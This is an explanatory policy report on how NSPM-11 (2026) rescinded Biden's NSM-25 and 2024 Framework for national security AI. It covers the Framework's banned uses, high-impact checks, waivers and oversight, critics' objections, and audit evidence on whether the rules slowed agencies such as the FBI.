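# How NSPM-11 Replaced the Biden Administration's Rules for National Security AI

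## What are the rules for national security AI, and who can change them?

The United States government has one set of rules for using artificial intelligence in ordinary public business, such as paying benefits, and another for using it in intelligence, military command and weapons. From October 2024, the main national security rules were President Joe Biden's memorandum, known as NSM-25, and a companion document, the 2024 Framework. The Framework listed banned uses of AI and the checks agencies had to make before risky uses. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Framework is the clearest example of associated guidance because Biden's officials wrote it to carry out one section of NSM-25.

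NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, in full. Section 3(f) reads, "This memorandum hereby rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance," and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released the same day, uses the same two verbs. The rescission therefore covered NSM-25's directions on visas for foreign AI specialists and on government testing of commercial models, as well as its restrictions. A common account describes a narrower change. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of expert assessments from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Trump as "revoking certain restrictions" of the Biden years, which suggests an amendment that left the rest of NSM-25 in place.

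NSPM-11 contains few detailed rules of its own. Trump ordered other people to write an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a new policy for AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. Each was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The old rules ended the day he signed NSPM-11, before most of the new ones existed.

### What counts as a national security system

Congress defined "national security system" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) for federal information security, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). The term covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses as an integral part of a weapon or for intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or anything else "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". It also covers any system that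 the agency must protect at all times under the procedures for classified information.

National security systems include software that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, networks that carry orders to troops, and guidance computers in missiles. The Army's ordinary payroll system is not one, because Congress excluded routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. That exclusion limits only the catch-all category of mission-critical systems, so a personnel database that is classified throughout would still count.

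The rules that apply to an AI system depend on the work it does, whichever agency owns it. A language model that helps the Army draft job advertisements falls under the civilian rules. If the same model is used on a classified network to help plan an operation, the national security rules apply. Much of NSPM-11 uses a broader term, the "national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems "or otherwise serve[s] a national security role". But the new governance policy that Trump ordered is for national security systems, so the older statutory definition of those systems still determines where it applies.

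### Why there are two tracks

The civilian rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office that supervises federal agencies. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by the office's director, Vought (2025), excludes any AI that is a component of a national security system. According to a footnote, such systems "are governed through other policy". Thomson Reuters' legal analysis, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025), notes that the Biden budget office had made the same exclusion.

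Part of the reason is legal. Federal information security law gives the budget office's director general oversight of agencies' information security, but the U.S. Code's *National security systems* section, 44 U.S.C. 3557, makes the head of each agency that runs such a system responsible for protecting it. Secrecy is another part, since an intelligence agency could hardly describe its surveillance tools publicly. The civilian rules rely on public disclosure and require most large agencies to post an AI strategy on their websites, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

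The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required every federal use of AI to fall under either the civilian memorandum or the Framework itself. Once the Framework was cancelled, neither document covered national security systems, because the civilian memorandum still excluded them. Other policies remained. In his footnote, Vought referred agencies to the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. He did not name NSM-25 or the Framework, although both were in force when he signed.

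### Who can issue a rule, and who can end it

The rules in this area take five main forms, and they differ mostly in who has to agree before they change.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Who can change or end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by a later statute; courts can strike it down | The definition of a national security system |
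| Executive order | The president | That president or any successor; Congress can override it by statute | Executive Order 14110 (2023) |
| National security memorandum | The president | The same as for an executive order | NSM-25 (2024), NSPM-11 (2026) |
| Budget office memorandum | The director of the Office of Management and Budget | The director, or the president by instruction | M-24-10 (2024), M-25-21 (2025) |
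| Pentagon directive | The department's leadership | The department's leadership, or the president by instruction | Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) |

An executive order has no more legal force than a presidential memorandum. Near the end of the Clinton administration, the president's counsel asked the Justice Department whether the two differed. The department answered in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that the substance of a president's decision gives it force, whatever the document is called. Its lawyers cited a 1945 opinion that had treated a letter from President Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law despite its informality.

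Under the same opinion, a presidential directive stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until a president takes some later action, unless its text provides otherwise. This is the executive branch's own reading, not a court ruling, but agencies follow it. Biden's memorandum therefore remained in effect after his presidency without being renewed. Because it rested on presidential authority alone, Trump could end it with a sentence, without a vote in Congress or a period of public comment.

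The two forms do differ in publicity. Executive orders and other documents of "general applicability and legal effect" must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to a Congressional Research Service guide to presidential directives (2019). A national security memorandum goes to named officials (NSPM-11 has fifteen addressees), and a president can keep some or all of it secret. NSM-25, for example, had a classified annex.

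Only a president could remove the whole set of rules, but officials below the president could change parts of it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, had the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main security departments, approve the Framework and allowed it to make revisions. In principle, Trump's officials could therefore have rewritten the list of banned uses at a committee meeting. They could not have dropped the list, because NSM-25 required any successor to the Framework to include guidance on prohibited activities and minimum checks for high-impact ones. The Framework let department heads add categories to its lists but gave them no power to remove any.

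The civilian memorandum is harder to abolish because Congress required the budget office to issue one in the AI in Government Act of 2020. A new director can rewrite it, as Vought did, but some version must exist while that statute is in force. NSM-25 had a weaker basis. According to its first section, it was issued in response to an instruction in one of Biden's own executive orders.

If an agency's use of AI would break a statute or violate the Constitution, it remains unlawful even after a president cancels a memorandum that also forbade it. Acting on presidential authority alone, Trump could remove only the rules that Biden had added the same way.

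None of these documents gives a member of the public a way to enforce it. NSPM-11 ends with a clause denying that it creates "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone could enforce against the government. NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework had the same standard clause. If an agency had skipped the required checks while the Framework was in force, and its AI had wrongly marked a traveller as a security threat, the traveller could not have sued for breach of the Framework. A claim would have needed some other basis, such as a privacy statute or the constitutional right to due process. Compliance depended on each agency's chief AI officer, its privacy and civil liberties officials, and the president's national security adviser, who received their reports. The Biden rules were binding on agencies as instructions from a superior, who could withdraw them.

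### From the 2023 order to NSPM-11

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 required White House national security officials to prepare a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The budget office issued the civilian rules first, in March 2024, as memorandum M-24-10. NSM-25 and the Framework followed on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office.

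Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not end NSM-25, although the memorandum existed to carry out that order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation ended the order itself but did not deal with what agencies had done under it. NSM-25 was also a presidential directive in its own right, so by the Justice Department's reasoning it remained in force until a president acted on it directly. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of the policies he had inherited.

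On the civilian side, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, but NSM-25 remained in force for another fourteen months. Biden was president for fewer than three of the roughly nineteen months it lasted. Agencies' deadline for starting the Framework's risk checks, 180 days after it appeared, fell in April 2025, so the job of applying Biden's rules went almost entirely to officials who answered to Trump.

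The Pentagon acted before the White House did. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum under the name of the Department of War (2026), the Defense Department's secondary title since September 2025. He ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board could therefore waive the department's own policies but not rules set by Congress. It is less clear whether it could also waive requirements set by a president. Read literally, a presidential memorandum is non-statutory, but a cabinet secretary normally cannot waive the president's instructions, and Hegseth's memorandum did not mention NSM-25. For almost five months, Pentagon staff were under Hegseth's order to remove obstacles while NSM-25, which required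 some of those obstacles, was still formally in force.

Trump ended that overlap on 5 June 2026. ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was by then in an open dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted contract terms to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Trump turned to the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for those systems, and to the budget office for a policy to replace the Framework. Biden had wanted the Framework to match the civilian memorandum as closely as possible, and under NSPM-11 the new policy should likewise "maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as those in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

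## What did the Biden rules forbid and require?

The 2024 Framework gave agencies three lists. The first named nine purposes for which they could not use AI in national security systems. The second named high-impact uses, which were allowed only after certain checks. The third covered uses of AI in decisions about the government's own staff, which required the same checks and a few more. The Framework encouraged the checks for all other uses but did not require them.

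The rules applied to agencies' existing AI as well as new AI. NSM-25 extended them to every intelligence agency and to any other agency that used AI in a national security system, but exempted the Executive Office of the President, which houses the National Security Council's staff. The Framework also left out basic research, trials of products an agency was considering buying, and tests under controlled conditions.

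Suppose an intelligence agency wants software to help it decide which foreign travellers to label as suspected terrorists. The tool reads airline bookings, past journeys and intelligence reports for everyone due to fly to the United States, scores each person, and passes the highest scorers to an analyst, who decides whether to apply the label. A border officer sees any label when the traveller lands. Because the tool does intelligence work, the Framework would have governed it, not the civilian rules.

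### The nine prohibited uses

The White House's Framework began with a general rule that agencies could not use AI in ways that broke domestic or international law or posed "unacceptable levels of risk". It then barred them from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things.

| Banned purpose | Limiting words | What the limit left open |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising legally protected rights, such as free expression, association and assembly | "based solely on" | Tracking for which the agency had some further ground |
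| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "Unlawfully" | Any burden that the law allows |
| Disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | "Unlawfully" | Any distinction that the law allows |
| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Supporting the health of consenting government staff, and other reasons of that standing |
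| Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data | "relying solely on" | Inferences that combine a face or fingerprint with other data |
| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike | "without" testing and oversight | Estimates from a rigorously tested system under trained staff |
| Decide a person's immigration classification, asylum claim or admission to the country | "final determination" | Advice to a human who makes the decision |
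| Produce and circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output | "without sufficient warnings" | The same analysis with a clear label |
| Remove a human "in the loop" from actions behind the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | "critical to" | AI in less critical tasks, or alongside a human |

The rules banned six of these uses, as defined, regardless of any precautions. The entries on emotions, casualty estimates and AI-only intelligence were conditional.

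The Framework's ban on using AI to estimate civilian casualties was conditional. Before a strike, military planners estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill. They could use AI for this, and for spotting civilians near the target, if the system was rigorously tested for well-defined uses over its whole life and the trained people responsible for the estimates oversaw it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* gave casualty estimates as an example of a newly prohibited use without mentioning these conditions, which made the entry closer to a safety requirement than to a ban. Similarly, the entry on intelligence reports was a labelling rule that let an agency circulate an analysis written entirely by a machine as long as readers could tell.

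The exception for reading emotions was looser. The rules did not specify who would judge whether a reason was "justified", and they gave the health of consenting staff only as an example. An interrogator could at least have argued that the exception allowed software to look for signs of fear in a detainee.

The nuclear entry was one of the few blanket bans, according to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024), and it reaffirmed a long-standing American policy. It covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision about using nuclear weapons as well as those that carry it out, so it would have applied to a system that sent the president an attack warning that no human had checked.

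The opening phrase about intent limited all nine bans to what an agency was trying to do, so unintended harm was not a breach. If a quirk in its data made the traveller tool flag people of one religion far more often than others, the ban on disadvantaging people by religion would not have applied. The agency would have had to find the problem through the bias check required for any high-impact use. Read literally, the same phrase weakened even the nuclear ban. A command system that gave officers too little time to question its advice could have eroded human control without breaching the ban, unless someone had designed it to do so.

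Civil liberties lawyers objected most to the word "solely". When the rules appeared, the online law and policy journal Just Security published a collection of expert reactions. In it, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice observed that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech when they target someone. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) added that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got round similar restrictions in this way. For example, the ban would have prevented the agency from setting the traveller tool to flag people merely for attending a protest, but not from counting the protest together with a one-way ticket and a cash payment.

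The two entries with the word "unlawfully" added no new limit, because the conduct they described was already illegal, but they made the existing limit part of the instructions that each agency's AI officials had to enforce. On the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), held the evening before publication, a senior official described the prohibitions as "not surprising".

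Liang (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies could not waive any of the nine bans. They could waive only the checks on permitted uses.

### High-impact uses

A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to compare every existing or planned use with that definition. To make the job easier, the Framework presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome of any of these activities:

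- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, where the label could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the country or constitutional rights
- determining someone's immigration classification, asylum claim or admission
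- activities on a list in the civilian rules, if they took place in the United States, affected U.S. persons or had a bearing on immigration
- designing, testing, managing or disposing of sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and systems that someone might unintentionally make usable as weapons
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code unsupervised in risky ways, spread by itself, or damage critical infrastructure
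- using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis

The entry that borrowed from the civilian rules added far more uses than the others. It drew on an appendix to memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which OMB listed 14 purposes that it presumed to affect safety and 14 that it presumed to affect rights. These included running power grids and voting infrastructure, reading licence plates to follow cars over time, monitoring social media for law enforcement, and picking one face out of a crowd in a public place. An agency had to treat these uses as high-impact only in the three situations in the Framework's entry, or if they met the general definition. The presumption might therefore not have covered a system that monitored foreigners' social media in a foreign country for purposes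 unrelated to immigration.

The traveller tool would have qualified both because it helped to classify people as suspected terrorists and because the civilian list included immigration-related risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States. It would have qualified even though an analyst made the final decision, because a score that determines whose file the analyst opens has a significant influence on the outcome.

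Two activities appeared among both the bans and the high-impact uses. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but it could help an official make one after the agency had completed the checks. An intelligence report written only by AI was banned unless it carried a warning label, and a labelled report still needed the checks. The traveller tool could therefore contribute to a refusal of entry but could not issue one.

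The Framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and related policies. Breaking Defense noted that the Biden documents dealt instead with AI that analyses information and informs decisions, including decisions to use lethal force.

The category for federal personnel had a lower threshold. It covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a serious effect on a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. Hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance ratings and medical diagnoses counted automatically.

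### The checks before use

From April 2025 agencies were to follow twelve minimum practices before using any high-impact AI, old or new.

Agencies first had to write a risk and impact assessment. In it, they had to state the tool's purpose, list the ways it might fail, support the expected benefit with measurements or reasoned analysis, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. For the traveller tool, the alternatives might have been more analysts or simple name-matching against existing watchlists.

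This step matters because even a very accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a million people hold bookings in a month and ten of them are real suspects. The tool finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It produces about 1,009 flags, of which 1,000 are for innocent people. A vendor could truthfully call the tool 99.9 per cent accurate, even though more than 99 in every 100 flags would be wrong. The agency would have had to weigh the nine real suspects against the thousand mistakes. Under the Framework, it was not supposed to use the tool if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

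In the assessment, the agency also had to document where the data came from, how good they were, whether they suited the task and covered the range of cases the tool would handle, whether the source was reliable, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If a company had built the model and would not share its training data, the agency had to get an adequate description of the data from the company. A traveller tool trained mainly on journeys from Europe might do badly on passengers from West Africa, and the agency was supposed to notice this during the assessment.

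Next, the agency had to test the tool in a realistic context, since laboratory results were not enough. The Framework encouraged pilots and limited releases for the last stage of testing. For example, the agency might have run the traveller tool for three months on bookings to a single airport and compared its flags with the analysts' own conclusions, without acting on the flags. The agency was not supposed to deploy the tool unless the test confirmed that it worked as intended and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks.

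Agencies then had to have the system independently evaluated, "to the extent practicable". The evaluators could not be directly involved in developing the system, but they could work for the same agency. The rules named the chief AI officer as a possible evaluator. Evaluators had to share their findings with the agency's AI governance board.

The agency then had to check for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including whether the model performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. If the traveller tool wrongly flagged people of one national origin at four times the usual rate, the agency had to identify the causes and mitigate them. The rules set no numerical threshold for an unacceptable disparity.

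Agencies also had to guard against automation bias, the tendency of a tool's users to accept its output without question. In the example, an analyst who trusted every flag would label a thousand innocent people in a month. Agencies had to assess operators and train them in the particular product, its limits and its likely failures.

The Framework's requirement for human oversight was looser than many summaries suggest. Agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions based on AI, make clear who was accountable for them, and have a way to refer hard cases to senior leaders. Analysts did not have to approve every AI-generated label. An agency might have argued that having a supervisor review a weekly sample was appropriate oversight. But an automatic label that also settled whether someone could enter the country would have conflicted with the ban on final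 determinations.

Once the tool was running, the agency had to monitor and test it regularly, tell operators what it found, and deal with new risks. It also had to give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. People had to review periodically whether the risks, the benefits or the setting had changed. The Framework required these reviews only at "appropriate intervals", which left the timing to the agency, whereas OMB required civilian agencies to do them at least once a year and after any significant modification. The last practice required agencies to get senior leaders' approval for the riskiest uses and for uses that might harm the country's reputation or foreign policy.

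The Framework gave the government's own staff protections that it did not give the traveller. If AI informed a decision to deny an employee access to classified information, the agency had to notify the employee, as far as law and policy allowed, and where practicable offer a human review of any appeal. It also had to consult the workforce about such tools and seek consent "as appropriate". A traveller whom the terrorist-labelling tool had wrongly flagged had no right to learn that AI was involved.

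### Waivers, officers and records

An agency could skip one or more of the minimum practices if its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer first had to consult privacy and civil liberties officials or other relevant staff. The officer then had to explain in writing why, for that particular system, following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

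An agency's chief AI officer could grant a waiver for up to a year and renew it. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the agency's leaders immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treated these restrictions as measures against overuse. They also judged that the waiver power greatly raised the standing of every chief AI officer in the national security agencies.

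Suppose the agency had received a warning of an imminent attack before the independent evaluation of the traveller tool was complete. The chief AI officer could have waived the evaluation on the grounds that waiting would obstruct a critical operation. The agency would have started using the tool that day, but it would still have had to follow the other eleven practices. The waiver would have added one to the total published the following year.

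Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board, unless it already had them. The board brought together senior officials for technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy, purchasing, budgets, law and the agency's main mission. The chief AI officer, or someone the officer chose, chaired the board. The chief AI officer also promoted AI within the agency, removed barriers to its use, oversaw compliance, granted waivers, and could serve as the independent evaluator. The privacy and civil liberties officials were the main internal check on the officer, but they had only to be consulted on waivers and could not block them.

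Agencies also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses, giving the purpose, benefits and risks of each and the steps taken to manage those risks. FedScoop pointed out that, unlike civilian agencies, they did not have to publish these inventories. They did have to publish the number of waivers and any categories that department heads had added to the lists of banned or high-impact uses, leaving out anything classified. Privacy officials wrote a yearly report on their oversight, which was to be public as far as secrecy allowed. They also had to describe every waiver in the reports they already made to agency heads and committees of Congress under a 2007 law.

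### The objections of 2024

In July 2024, before the rules existed, the Brennan Center (2024) and eleven other civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sent a letter to the White House. They asked it to ban or heavily restrict many uses of AI, including mass surveillance, emotion recognition, risk scoring of individuals, predictive policing and the selection of targets for attack. They wanted waivers only where strictly necessary and for a limited time, and public disclosure of which systems the rules covered. They also wanted oversight from outside the security agencies, which they wrote "should not be allowed to grade" their own homework on AI.

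They got part of this. The Framework put emotion recognition on its banned list, with an exception. It classed most of the other uses it covered as high-impact, so agencies could continue them after completing the checks. Waivers had a time limit, but an officer could renew them indefinitely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told Just Security that he was encouraged to see any prohibited uses at all. He said the memorandum "kind of, maybe" placed meaningful limits on national security agencies.

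Outside oversight was the largest gap. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) found that oversight would take place mostly within each agency. Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024) reported the same complaint from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Toomey observed that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Patel doubted that internal watchdogs could do the job, writing that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices had consistently failed to stop religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists.

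Former White House officials shared the concern. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member, thought it was a problem that intelligence agencies ran the waiver process and judged their own compliance. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the council, noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress. She proposed that an interagency group review high-impact operations, much as one reportedly does for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The Framework contained no such review. Congress could get some information from the waiver details in the privacy officials' reports, but in Patel's experience such reports were often "sanitized".

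On the press call, a reporter from Defense One cited research by the AI Now Institute on the high error rates of commercial AI and the personal data behind it. The White House officials replied that agencies must accredit systems before using them, that pilots would expose problems, that a group of government lawyers was working on new legal questions, and that they would keep updating the Framework. All these safeguards were inside the executive branch, so they did not address the critics' concern about oversight. The text alone made the critics' case strong, whether or not any agency had misused AI.

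Others feared that the rules would hold the United States back. *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, warned that adversaries would not respect such limits and urged the government to keep reviewing the lists so that they did not rule out valuable uses. Brandon Pugh, R Street's policy director for cybersecurity, told Just Security that the technology was changing so fast that nobody could yet appreciate all its advantages. Neither the paper nor Pugh named a use that the Framework would wrongly have stopped. Because the bans were narrow, the time and staff needed for the checks were a likelier drawback than the loss of valuable uses.

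The administration replied that rules would speed agencies up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told officers at the National Defense University that "uncertainty breeds caution" (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). He compared the Framework to the safety standards of the early railways, which he said had let trains run faster. CSIS explained more concretely that officials in a large bureaucracy worry about breaking a rule they have never heard of, and that a written list of banned uses, with a procedure for approving risky ones, removes some of that fear. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on emerging technology, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum struck a good balance between clear limits and rapid adoption.

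This argument fits the bans better than the checks. Officials can easily understand a rule that AI may not decide asylum claims. But they would still have to ask a lawyer what counts as "sufficient" testing, "appropriate" oversight or evaluation that is independent "to the extent practicable", which could cause delays. Sullivan offered no figures for either effect. Much depended on how agencies put the rules into practice. Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) quotes Horowitz as saying that implementation would be "absolutely critical" whoever won the election.

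## Were the Biden rules applied, and did they slow the agencies down?

Trump justified NSPM-11 partly by blaming his predecessors for delay. In the memorandum's opening section, the White House accused previous administrations of having "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), White House officials called NSM-25 "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". They did not name a project that the rules had stopped or say how long any delay had lasted.

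The charge holds only if agencies were following Biden's rules and lost time by doing so. The rules were in force, but there is little public record of how agencies applied them, and much of the best evidence on delay dates from before agencies had to complete the required checks.

### NSM-25 under Trump

In his first two months, Trump signed two lists of Biden actions to revoke, and neither included NSM-25. The first, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), revoked 78 orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. Trump also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review every Biden national security memorandum for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values" and recommend which ones to rescind. He signed the second list, the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), on 14 March, about a week after that deadline. It included two Biden security memoranda,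 one on the foreign policy and national security workforce and one on arms transfers.

On 23 January, Trump ordered a review of existing AI policies. If agencies could not immediately suspend, revise or rescind a policy that stood in the way, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required them to grant "all available exemptions" under that policy in the meantime. Under the 2024 Framework, those exemptions would have been waivers. A chief AI officer who found a required check too slow therefore had some presidential encouragement to waive it, provided that one of the Framework's permitted reasons applied.

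Agencies were supposed to have the checks in place by 22 April 2025. In Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a podcast from that month, Brianna Rosen described NSM-25 as still in place "for now". Her guest Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, presumed that Trump's review covered the memorandum and said that policy for the security agencies was in "wait and see mode". The rules were binding when the deadline came, but officials deciding how much staff time to spend on them had good reason to doubt that they would last.

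### What the agencies did

The clearest sign that agencies were applying the rules comes from the intelligence agencies. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates all 18 of them, disclosed interim guidance on buying and using large general-purpose models. According to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*, the guidance recognised the Framework's principles. On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, his intelligence director, Avril Haines, signed a permanent directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

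Haines ordered a common risk management system that had to include at least the use restrictions and required checks in NSM-25 and the Framework. Each agency had 30 days to name a chief AI officer. It also had to carry out impact assessments, keep an inventory of restricted uses, and report every waiver within three days to a new chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. Some duties, such as listing AI models in a central registry, went beyond the Framework's.

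While staff were still drafting the directive, the intelligence community's AI chief, John Beieler, told The Washington Times (2024) that they intended it to last no matter who was in charge the following year. It formally survived Trump's return. ODNI amended it to reflect his orders against diversity programmes, but still required agencies to apply NSM-25 and the Framework.

Evidence from other agencies is more mixed. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and inventorying its AI uses. The article also listed 20 areas for improvement. According to the Department of Justice Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the FBI published an AI policy in October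 2024 and had begun to include national security uses in its inventory before any rule required it to.

Appointing officers and counting systems were only preparation, and none of these documents shows whether an agency put even one high-impact tool through all twelve checks. Congress had ordered inspectors general to audit the intelligence agencies' adoption of AI by December 2024, so the auditors at Justice, Energy and the Treasury did most or all of their fieldwork before Biden signed NSM-25. The Justice Department's team said it had not reviewed compliance with the memorandum. On 29 June 2026, more than three weeks after Trump cancelled NSM-25, the Department of War's inspector general announced a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to check what had become of earlier advice.

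### What auditors blamed for delay

The three audits are still useful because Congress had also asked what was holding AI back. Auditors heard about problems with money, staff and old computers in all three departments.

The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI, according to Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Its officials told the auditors that lack of funding was the main barrier. The office had sought money to explore AI in 2025, but the Treasury left it out of the department's budget request. Staff also lacked training, and the office had to finish moving to a secure cloud service before its systems could support AI. The auditors identified purchasing as another barrier. In February 2024 the office had gained the power to make research and prototype agreements outside the normal procurement rules, but the Treasury had not yet drafted the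 internal regulations for using it.

The Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office was using one AI tool, which another intelligence agency had supplied. Each month, the office's staff went through thousands of investigative reports and wrote about 800 intelligence products without automation. They had tried to get software for the job, but the DEA preferred to spend its limited budget on systems that everyone could use.

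Some offices were also waiting for instructions. The Department of Energy OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) counted 13 requirements in the 2022 law that applied to the department's intelligence office. The office had met one, and 11 of the others depended on action by the Director of National Intelligence. At the Treasury, the chief AI officer was delaying an internal policy until the director issued guidance.

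Those delays give some support to Jake Sullivan's argument that officials move more slowly when they are unsure of the rules. The Treasury office was waiting for guidance under a section of the 2022 law, and Biden's restrictions arrived as part of that guidance when Haines signed ICD 505, which cited the section, after the auditors had finished their fieldwork. But it is also fair to call it bureaucracy when a small office will not write its own policy until a distant superior has written one, and Trump's complaint about "previous administrations" was broad enough to cover that.

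The audits cannot clear NSM-25 of slowing agencies down. Nobody could have complained to the auditors about checks that were not yet required.

### The FBI's backlog

The administration's best evidence is in the Justice Department audit, although the White House did not cite it. The FBI's AI Ethics Council, set up in 2021, had to approve any AI project that moved beyond research. Teams submitted a form describing the project's purpose, benefits, risks and privacy issues, discussed them with the council, and waited for a majority vote. Between January 2022 and July 2024 the council approved 20 uses, taking 40 days on average.

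In 2024 the FBI paused these reviews, except for urgent cases, because new rules such as the civilian memorandum M-24-10 had changed what it needed to check. It then reworked the process in anticipation of NSM-25 and did not plan to resume reviews until January 2025. By July 2024, 17 proposals had been waiting for an average of 173 days, one of them for 302 days. The council had approved only one use that year. The queue was likely to grow because the FBI stopped exempting AI on national security systems from the council's review, expecting NSM-25 to require such scrutiny.

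Biden's rule-making slowed at least one major security agency, and NSM-25 contributed to the delay before it was issued. The size of the effect is less certain than the figures suggest, because the 40-day average covers finished cases and the 173-day average covers unfinished ones, some of which teams had submitted before the pause. The auditors did not review the council's process comprehensively. FBI and drug enforcement staff had also not directly cited the changing rules as a barrier; the auditors added them to the list.

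The FBI stopped because it did not know what the next set of rules would require, not because it had tried the Framework's checks and found them slow. Any rewrite of the rules can cause such a pause. Trump's own reviews left the future of NSM-25 open for more than sixteen months, and NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy and yearly reviews of agency guidance, which could cause further pauses.

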